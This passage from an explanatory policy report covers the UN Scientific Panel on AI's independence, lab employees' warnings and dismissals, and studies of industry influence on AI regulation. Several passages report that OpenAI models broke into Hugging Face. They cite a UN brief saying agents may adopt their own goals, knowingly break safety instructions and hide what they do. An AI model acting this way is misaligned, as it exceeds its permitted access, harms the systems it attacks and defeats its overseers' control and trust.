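| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopian | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
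| Silvio Savarese | Italian | Chief scientist at Salesforce, and a Stanford professor |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russian | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a Russian bank |
| Román Orús | Spanish | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |

A few others run or have founded smaller firms. The EU's rule would keep most of the people in the table off its panel. Nickel comes closest to being a lab safety researcher, as the only one of the six listed as working on alignment. None of the 40 is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models caused most of the alarm in 2026. The UN accepted the conflicts of interest that come with company staff without getting anyone who has inside knowledge of those models.

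### Company evidence in the preliminary report

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven subjects, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do.

Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel's preliminary report depends on companies for much of its evidence about the newest models. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and forecasts of how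 quickly AI agents will manage longer tasks. They argue that the panel should have explained how it took the source of this evidence into account, not that it should have ignored the evidence.

flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a critical blog post, gives a more specific case. It says that the report's box on dangerous cyber abilities supports its claims about Anthropic's Mythos with three documents. Two are from Anthropic, and a participant in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected partners, wrote the third for Mozilla. The post calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents. That may be hard on Mozilla, which can speak for its own experience, but it had the model only because Anthropic had provided it.

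If the post describes the references correctly, the panel missed better evidence. The British AI Security Institute had published its own tests of Mythos more than two months earlier.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. It describes two ways to understand the incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

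Two days later Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, which also heard from the heads of AI labs. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for the licensing of frontier AI. In Pielke's terms, the panel is supposed to be a science arbiter, but Bengio, its co-chair, was acting as an issue advocate. He has openly supported licensing since at least 2023, so this was not dishonest. Still, governments may find it hard to separate the panel's findings from its co-chair's proposals when they hear both in the same week.

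### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September, the British outlet Byline Times questioned the panel's independence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the large AI companies it has assessed. The headline names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UN's reported concession is a single word, "conflicts", in one outlet's headline. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, which predates the story, says that members must disclose their interests to help keep their advice impartial, but it does not include any of the disclosures. The headline supports only the conclusion that some members have interests of the kind the resolution requires them to disclose. It does not show that the UN thinks these interests affected the panel's findings.

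An expert tied to a lab's funder is in a different position from one who works for the lab or owns part of it.

| Tie | What the expert could gain or lose | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or contract with a lab | Pay, promotion, permission to speak | Banned during the term if it could affect independence | Allowed, with disclosure to the UN |
| Shares in a lab | The value of the shares | Public declaration; no explicit ban | Allowed, with disclosure to the UN |
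| Grant from a donor who also invested in a lab | Future grants | Public declaration if it could cast doubt on independence | Allowed, with disclosure to the UN if it could affect impartiality |

A professor's AI safety research may be funded by a foundation whose founder owns shares in Anthropic. The professor would not gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, but may want another grant and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the founder, who would gain. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the grant, whether it is still running and whether the founder chooses the projects. Ian Hogarth's stake in Anthropic was a simpler problem because he could sell it.

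The word "financed" also covers both donations and share purchases. OpenAI began as a non-profit that accepted donations. Someone who donated then has no financial reason to protect it now, unlike someone who bought shares.

The September brief is some evidence that members do not go easy on the labs. It warned world leaders that the way companies train AI agents may lead the agents to deceive people, a warning that an investor in OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. But funding can also affect which subjects experts study. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems much less. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

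Even a complete list of grants could not show that donors caused this. A donor who worries about catastrophic risk will look for researchers who already share the worry. The money then helps those researchers build careers and reputations that make them obvious candidates for a UN panel, without changing anyone's opinion.

The panel's funding is only partly public. The preliminary report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the amounts and conditions, along with every member's declaration of interests, and setting up a committee that could exclude members from particular decisions. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its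 authors' declarations confidential and has a committee review them. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the critics are not hostile to the whole idea.

Publishing the declarations would let readers check Ahmed's allegation name by name. The EU already publishes its panel's declarations. Three months before the story, Tucker and colleagues warned the UN that it needed to do the same to avoid accusations of undue industry influence.

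### A definition without developers

The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks the UN panel favours industry in a less obvious way. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four official definitions of AI.

- In 2019 the OECD wrote of systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people have "designed to operate" with some autonomy.
- In 2023 it dropped both phrases and said that objectives could be explicit or implicit.
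- The EU's AI Act restored the words about design in 2024.
- The UN panel's report describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". It does not mention objectives, or anyone who designs the system.

On this account, a definition like the panel's makes AI sound as if nobody had made it, so policymakers who adopt it may forget to ask who built a system and why. Salvaggio attributes the change partly to Bengio's concern about AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect, and argues that such warnings also advertise how powerful the companies' products are.

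The comparison shows that the definitions refer less to people, but it is weaker evidence of industry influence. The OECD removed the term "human-defined" nearly two years before the panel existed. There is also a scientific reason to remove it, because training can give a model aims that nobody chose. A definition does not decide who is responsible. The EU's definition also lacks "human-defined", but the AI Act still places legal duties on the companies that provide models. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

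The wording still matters. For example, an account of the Hugging Face break-in that mentions only what the models perceived, learned and did would leave out OpenAI's decision to test them with their safeguards reduced or off.

### Independence from governments

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that governments broadly agreed the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but disagreed about how independent it should be from governments. Developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding it and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

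Oweke's essay does not argue for complete separation. Scientists need to be able to publish findings that governments dislike, but governments may ignore a panel that takes no notice of their priorities. The IPCC balances these needs with detailed procedures that take years. The UN's AI panel has to report every year. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for it, so the resolution did not even say who would write them.

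Limiting companies' involvement does not solve this problem. The resolution bars UN employees from membership but not people who advise governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov works for Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Three governments help pay for the panel, and the General Assembly can reconsider its terms in 2027.

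According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for work and money. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the panel's findings need no approval from the UN. If that holds, the panel's members have more freedom over their text than the IPCC's scientists, whose summaries governments edit line by line.

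The EU panel is closer to political power. The Commission appoints its members, and the AI Office helps run its secretariat, has a say in its procedures and decides what happens to its alerts. In November the EU was seeking a global agreement on AI that would need American support, which might give the Commission a diplomatic reason to close an alert about an American model. There is no sign that it has done so, but barring lab employees from the panel would not prevent it.

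### The cost of excluding company staff

A panel without lab employees has fewer people who know what unreleased models can do. Published research lags behind these models, and outsiders may hear about a new one only when its developer chooses to tell them, as OpenAI did when it shared its first o3 results for Bengio's earlier assessment.

Before the UN settled its rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise. It would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee but allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. It also proposed separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. The Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) explains that the industry council would supply current information about new risks. Under this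 plan, company staff could have explained how a test works without voting on the panel's conclusions from it.

The UN put company staff on the panel itself, but this may have helped less than it seems. A researcher at Google DeepMind may know about an unreleased Google model but cannot tell the UN about it without the company's permission. Such members can freely share only general experience, such as how tests go wrong or why a benchmark score misleads. Former employees have much of that experience too, and they can usually speak more freely.

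Pay also affects who can take part. UN panel members are unpaid, according to a Citizen Portal summary of a UN briefing, and are expected to give the panel a good deal of their time. A large company can easily spare an employee for this, while a small university may struggle to. The EU pays its panel members for the tasks the AI Office gives them.

Companies have other ways to reach the UN. Common Dreams reports that the ITU set up a commission on AI in July 2026, with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as a co-chair and members including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Officials who hear from Clark there at least know that he works for Anthropic.

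The EU loses less by excluding company staff because the Commission can legally demand what they know. Its experts can also evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, which would give them first-hand knowledge without a job at a lab. The UN panel has neither power. It can ask OpenAI for the records of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI does not have to provide them.

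## Researchers who spoke apart from their employers

OpenAI can refuse to give the UN panel its records of the Hugging Face break-in, but some OpenAI employees know what happened. Since 2024, lab researchers have repeatedly tried to inform governments and the public in their own names. They have supplied details that executives left out, and California law now reflects one of their arguments. OpenAI has dismissed some of the people involved, and others have resigned.

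### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and the weakness of their safeguards, but had little obligation to tell governments. Employees could help hold the companies accountable, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

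Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, according to TIME, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

The OpenAI staff had a financial reason to be careful. Quartz reported that people who refused to sign the company's confidentiality agreements lost their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the named signers, had recently left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as a person.

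The signers asked AI companies to make four promises:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff had already earned.
2. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

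The fourth promise was the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide that the other channels had failed and then publish the company's secrets. The signers limited it by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use that first.

The signers addressed companies, but members of Congress took up their complaint. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August about the letter and a separate complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also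 wrote to Altman, citing press coverage of the insiders' warnings.

### Insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four witnesses who had left AI companies, in the last of its "Oversight of AI" hearings. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records Josh Hawley saying that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. Hawley thought the new witnesses had less reason to give a rosy account.

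Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board rather than its research staff, described a failure in the release of GPT-4. Altman had stressed the model's long evaluation to senators in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve the use of OpenAI's products, but Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without that board's approval.

Hawley read Toner part of Altman's 2023 testimony about extensive testing, outside experts and independent audits, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said it could accurately describe the company's activities, but she thought it mattered more how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether safety staff joined a project at the start or a couple of weeks before launch. She wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work staff could fit in.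 Confidentiality obligations limited what she could reveal, so her examples came largely from press reports.

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on the team studying how people could understand and control advanced AI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that his team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

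Saunders's knowledge had limits too. He told senators that OpenAI's new o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But he had left OpenAI in February, seven months before it announced o1, so he was probably relying on what the company had published. His evidence about security was much more valuable, since few outsiders could have known what he described.

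In *Oversight of AI*, Margaret Mitchell (2024), a former Google researcher, explained how ordinary career incentives worked against caution. Google gave staff promotions and raises for launching things, but, she said, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She and her colleagues therefore turned a safety practice into something they could launch by introducing model cards, documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. Labs now publish their own versions, and the International AI Safety Report relies on them.

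Mitchell had different priorities from Toner and Saunders, who concentrated on AGI. She wanted companies to document their training data and governments to fund research into how that data affects a model's behaviour. She thought this would help with both discrimination and catastrophic risks, because a model is most likely to do something harmful when its training data contains something similar. The fourth witness, David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, described an industry joke in which regulators are a bear chasing the technology companies. The bear eats only the slowest, so a company just has to look more responsible than one of its rivals.

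### From the witnesses' requests to law

The former insiders asked for several things that governments have since adopted, at least in part.

| Request | Witnesses | What governments had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of how companies test models and manage risks | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | California requires it; New York will from January 2027 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | California protects some lab employees |
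| Testing or audits by outsiders | Toner, Saunders | The EU code requires it in many cases; Illinois will from 2027 |
| An independent oversight body | Saunders | New York has opened an AI oversight office |

These ideas were already in SB 1047, which was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision when the witnesses spoke. The bill included safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

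The right-to-warn letter is more likely to have influenced the law. Two weeks after it appeared, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the California bill, opened with the letter's first three paragraphs. It also used the signers' words to describe the bill's purpose as preventing "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The signers had also listed inequality and misinformation, but the staff left these out when they repeated the phrase in their conclusion.

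At that stage, SB 1047 protected employees only if they reported that a developer was breaking the bill's own rules. The letter's signers had complained that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, when much of what worried them was legal. The governor's working group made the same argument in 2025, and SB 53 then protected employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, even if no one has broken a law. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, noted that the bill matched the working group's advice. Industry associations opposed the protection, so the insiders' arguments prevailed over their industry's objections.

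### The employees who backed SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, a larger group of about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain or help attackers damage critical infrastructure, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers.

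The claim about feasibility was useful to Newsom because opponents said the bill would slow innovation, and the signers included people who knew what testing involved. Whether testing should be compulsory was a political question, and their jobs gave them no special authority on it. Not all the signers were researchers; one was the head of legal at xAI.

OpenAI opposed the bill, so its staff who signed were contradicting their employer. Anthropic had said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so its staff who signed went only a little further than Amodei had. In a letter that August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had both left OpenAI, accused the company of fearmongering. They praised Anthropic for engaging with the bill, though they disagreed with some of the changes it had requested. Newsom later vetoed the bill.

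### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's models made news by breaking into Hugging Face, lab employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The signers did not yet ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

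The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatories that day.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% |

Of these, 867 gave their names and 267, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. A day later the total had passed 1,200.

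The signatories include Amodei, Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their signatures made the statement harder to ignore but also harder to interpret, because an Anthropic researcher who signs beside the chief executive takes little risk and may even feel some pressure to join in. No serving OpenAI employee put their name to the right-to-warn letter in 2024, but many put their names to this statement. They may have felt freer to speak, or asking for government help may just be safer than criticising an employer.

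The request also resembled company policy. Anthropic had argued in research published in June, according to Nolan's summary, that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI's acceleration. Explaining why he signed, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI cited the company's stated position that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress and said he strongly agreed with it. Stephanie Chan of Google, by contrast, stressed that she had signed in a personal capacity.

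The 70 comments beneath the statement show much more disagreement than the signature count does. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Danny Sawyer, who works on frontier AI at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but wanted people to plan it before a crisis. Another OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead. The count also includes recruiters and sales staff, so it does not measure what safety researchers think.

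### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and resigned in early September 2026. Coxon said that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Daniel Castro relays both statements and criticises Hubinger's estimate in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*.

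Castro argues that nothing like human extinction by AI has ever happened, so we have no past cases to calculate its probability from. To cause extinction, AI would have to become far more capable, develop goals that conflict with ours, gain resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining barrier. Researchers have seen parts of this sequence in experiments, but Castro finds little evidence that all of it will occur.

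He is right that Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and not a measurement. But people often have to estimate the chance of something unprecedented, and a lack of past cases does not make the chance small. Officials could get more from Hubinger by asking how likely each step in Castro's sequence is and which test results would change the estimate.

Coxon's claim was of a different kind, about what colleagues believe. Someone who has worked at a lab is a good source on that, though this doesn't show that the colleagues are right. Toner had made much the same claim to the Senate in 2024, when she said the biggest gap between insiders and the public was that many people at the labs took AGI and its dangers entirely seriously.

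Hubinger's estimate was also less of a break with Anthropic than it might seem. Toner's written testimony quotes Amodei putting the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Such a catastrophe could leave survivors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both men thought the danger was considerable.

Coxon may have later testified. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) included a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" repeating an AI warning in testimony, but the video's title does not name the witness or the body that heard the testimony.

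### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was public by 2 October 2026. All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the allegedly shared information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

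In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported that both sides set out their cases on 9 October. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

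Korbak said the more specific reason OpenAI had given was the way he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had not told him what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

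These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told it something that company policy did not allow. A lab has good reasons to protect details of its security, especially after a break-in. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how the company had treated similar breaches by staff outside safety. OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other researchers with safety backgrounds, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

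Even if OpenAI was within its rights, the dismissals could reduce what governments learn. In August, OpenAI had pointed California legislators to outside reviews as evidence that it was not the only one checking its work. Such reviews depend on employees answering questions candidly, and after October they may prefer to clear every answer with a lawyer. METR had already published its report on the break-in in late August, so any damage would be to later investigations. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside it.

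### What the law protects

California's SB 53 would probably not have protected what Korbak says he did, because it covers reports to government authorities and METR is a private organisation. An employee who gave the same information to the state attorney general might have been protected if it concerned a catastrophic risk. The law therefore protects employees more when they make a formal complaint than when they answer an invited investigator's questions, although the investigator may understand the answers better than the authorities would.

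Even an employee covered by SB 53 might have no protection when reporting bias or bad medical advice, unless another law applied. It is also unclear whether a researcher could safely take concerns to the British institute or the UN panel, since neither is an American authority.

Federal protection depends more on the subject of the complaint. The whistleblowers who went to the SEC in 2024 could argue that OpenAI's agreements broke rules that the SEC enforces. A researcher who thinks a lab has run too few tests may have no such rule to cite. Toner asked Congress for clear channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. Saunders also wanted a named point of contact in government, because an employee with an urgent worry may not know which agency would understand it.

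### Correction or shared assumptions

Former and current employees have corrected the companies' public accounts in ways that outsiders could not. Executives had told senators about their safety tests, but Saunders disclosed the security flaws and Toner disclosed a release that bypassed an approval process. Insiders also supported outside audits and whistleblower protection, which many companies or their trade associations opposed.

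Leach's study of the Senate hearings, including this one, is less favourable. It suggests that witnesses who criticise the industry may still share its ideas about AI. Some evidence supports this. The right-to-warn signers began by affirming AI's "unprecedented benefits". Saunders told senators he had lost faith in OpenAI, but by July 2026 he was working at Anthropic, as was Daniel Ziegler, another signer of the letter. Both seem to have objected to how one company was building advanced AI rather than to private companies building it.

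But insiders do not share every industry assumption. Toner told Hawley that companies used competition with China as an all-purpose excuse to avoid regulation, which contradicts one of the three ideas that Leach found in the hearings. She later helped Congress with a problem that the labs also wanted solved. According to CSET (2026), the research centre she now leads, she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 about Chinese firms' "distillation attacks", which use an American model's answers to train a rival.

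Shared beliefs are a bigger problem when officials judge an appeal by how many people signed it. People who expect AGI soon and fear it are more likely to take a safety job at a lab, so lab employees' signatures are not fully independent judgements. The same outside experts also endorse many of their appeals. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell backed the right-to-warn letter and, two months later, wrote with the law professor Lawrence Lessig in support of SB 1047 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024).

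Officials can rely on insiders most for what they saw firsthand, such as whether a team had time to finish its tests. Insiders are less reliable guides to which dangers deserve the most attention, because their employers and their own reasons for joining a lab have influenced what they study. Mitchell had also worked in the industry, but she told the same senators to start with the training data.

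## What studies of company influence on AI policy show

Researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news stories and counted the sources in public comments to look for wider patterns of company influence, because a single hearing or panel cannot show how often companies get their way. Most of these studies treat a company, or the whole industry, as one actor, so they provide more evidence about executives, lobbyists and policy staff than about the safety researchers who work for the same firms.

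### What policy experts perceive

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one with a group, about company influence on American AI policy. The interviewees worked in Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and a few were European. Each saw a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most at the time.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. Information management means withholding facts or releasing only the flattering ones, and interviewees cited how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4. Only one interviewee mentioned the information overload that Wagner found in pollution rules.

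Some of the examples directly concern technical expertise. A think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows more of the numbers and can always produce others. The same staffer remembered witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed helpful information with points that served the company, so legislators had to separate the two.

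These counts, including the 15 of 17 for agenda-setting, measure what experts believed. They do not show that agenda-setting worked, or that it worked better than lobbying. Several interviewees may have drawn on the same news stories, and the list itself may have prompted some answers. Interviewees also could not report influence they never noticed. Wei and colleagues found them through referrals, searches and lists of experts rather than at random, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which left out the people who knew what the companies had asked for and whether they got it. However, people interviewed anonymously can describe private dinners and meetings that no transcript records.

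The interviewees were also less alarmed than the counts suggest. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules designed to keep out competitors, which only three discussed. Together they named 14 goals for regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which outcomes counted as capture.

### Capture in the news

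Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news coverage. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and searched 100 articles for them. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had already made of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three sets of events: the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the Seoul summit, and the Paris summit. To select these stories, the team narrowed more than 24,000 search results to Reuters, which they chose as a reliable outlet, then to relevant headlines, and took a sample of what remained.

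They found 249 instances, 170 of them in the Reuters stories. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and what the team calls "elusion of law", such as ignoring or misreading copyright, privacy and competition rules. About half the articles contained an argument justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The two sets of articles gave very different results.

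| Found in | Hand-collected articles (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |

Reports of lobbying were about 13 times as common in articles that people had collected because they were about capture as in the other articles. The higher rate reflects how the team chose the articles, and the lower rate probably reflects how seldom private lobbying makes the news, so neither rate measures how common lobbying is.

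The coding was also difficult. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. A different pair of readers might well have settled on different answers.

Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters stories, largely because their definition is broad. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law, but that alone does not change any official's decision. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of such a change. The team acknowledges that it did not measure the extent of capture, although it urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what an investigator might look for. Using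 it, the team identified ten prominent revolving-door cases, including four in which officials held a stake in a company while in office.

### What companies put in writing

When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send a written comment. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files on particular proposals, at ten agencies. They removed comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical ones from mass campaigns. That left 2,664. They then used software to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against about a hundred documents marked by hand.

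Long comments tend to cite more sources than short ones, so a simple count would mostly show who writes long comments. The team instead used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in comments of the same length. The model also allowed for organisations that commented repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations. It gives each group's citations as a ratio to those of businesses. A typical business comment of average length cited about four sources, and the last column multiplies that figure by each group's ratio.

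| Commenter | Citations compared with a business, at equal length | Sources in a comment of average length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses cited less than half as much as universities or civil society groups. These ratios are uncertain, and universities could plausibly have cited anywhere from 1.7 to 3.3 times as much as businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did.

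Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. If companies were using comments to overwhelm agencies with technical material, their comments should contain more of it than other people's, but they contained less. This finding covers only comments, and the same companies also lobby, talk to journalists and testify to Congress.

I would give this result less weight than a sample this large would usually deserve, because the method excludes much of what worried Wagner. It compares comments of equal length, which removes differences in volume. The team also left out the reports and articles that commenters attached, so a company that overwhelmed an agency with attachments would look restrained. Trade associations may do some of the citing for their members, since they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual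 firms. Counting citations also cannot reveal a test result that a company withheld.

Businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, though the team had expected them to, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health. About 56% of the 779 commenters examined cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. Those 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Officials who want to guard against self-serving evidence would do better to watch for frequent self-citers than to distrust one sector.

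The paper's discussion says at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often, but its figures contradict this. About 16% of the research papers that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints. Nearly two-thirds of the papers they cited from their own research were preprints that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted, compared with 39% for universities.

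This study counts every kind of firm as "business", so the result may not hold for frontier labs, which publish far more research than most companies. The study also does not show whether any citation changed a rule, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Companies that cite little evidence have often asked governments for "evidence-based" policy, and Tran and colleagues suspect that this is partly a way to delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the earlier argument behind this suspicion in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept the use of evidence, but argue that a government that waits for a high standard of proof will neglect some risks, because of who produces the proof and what is easy to prove.

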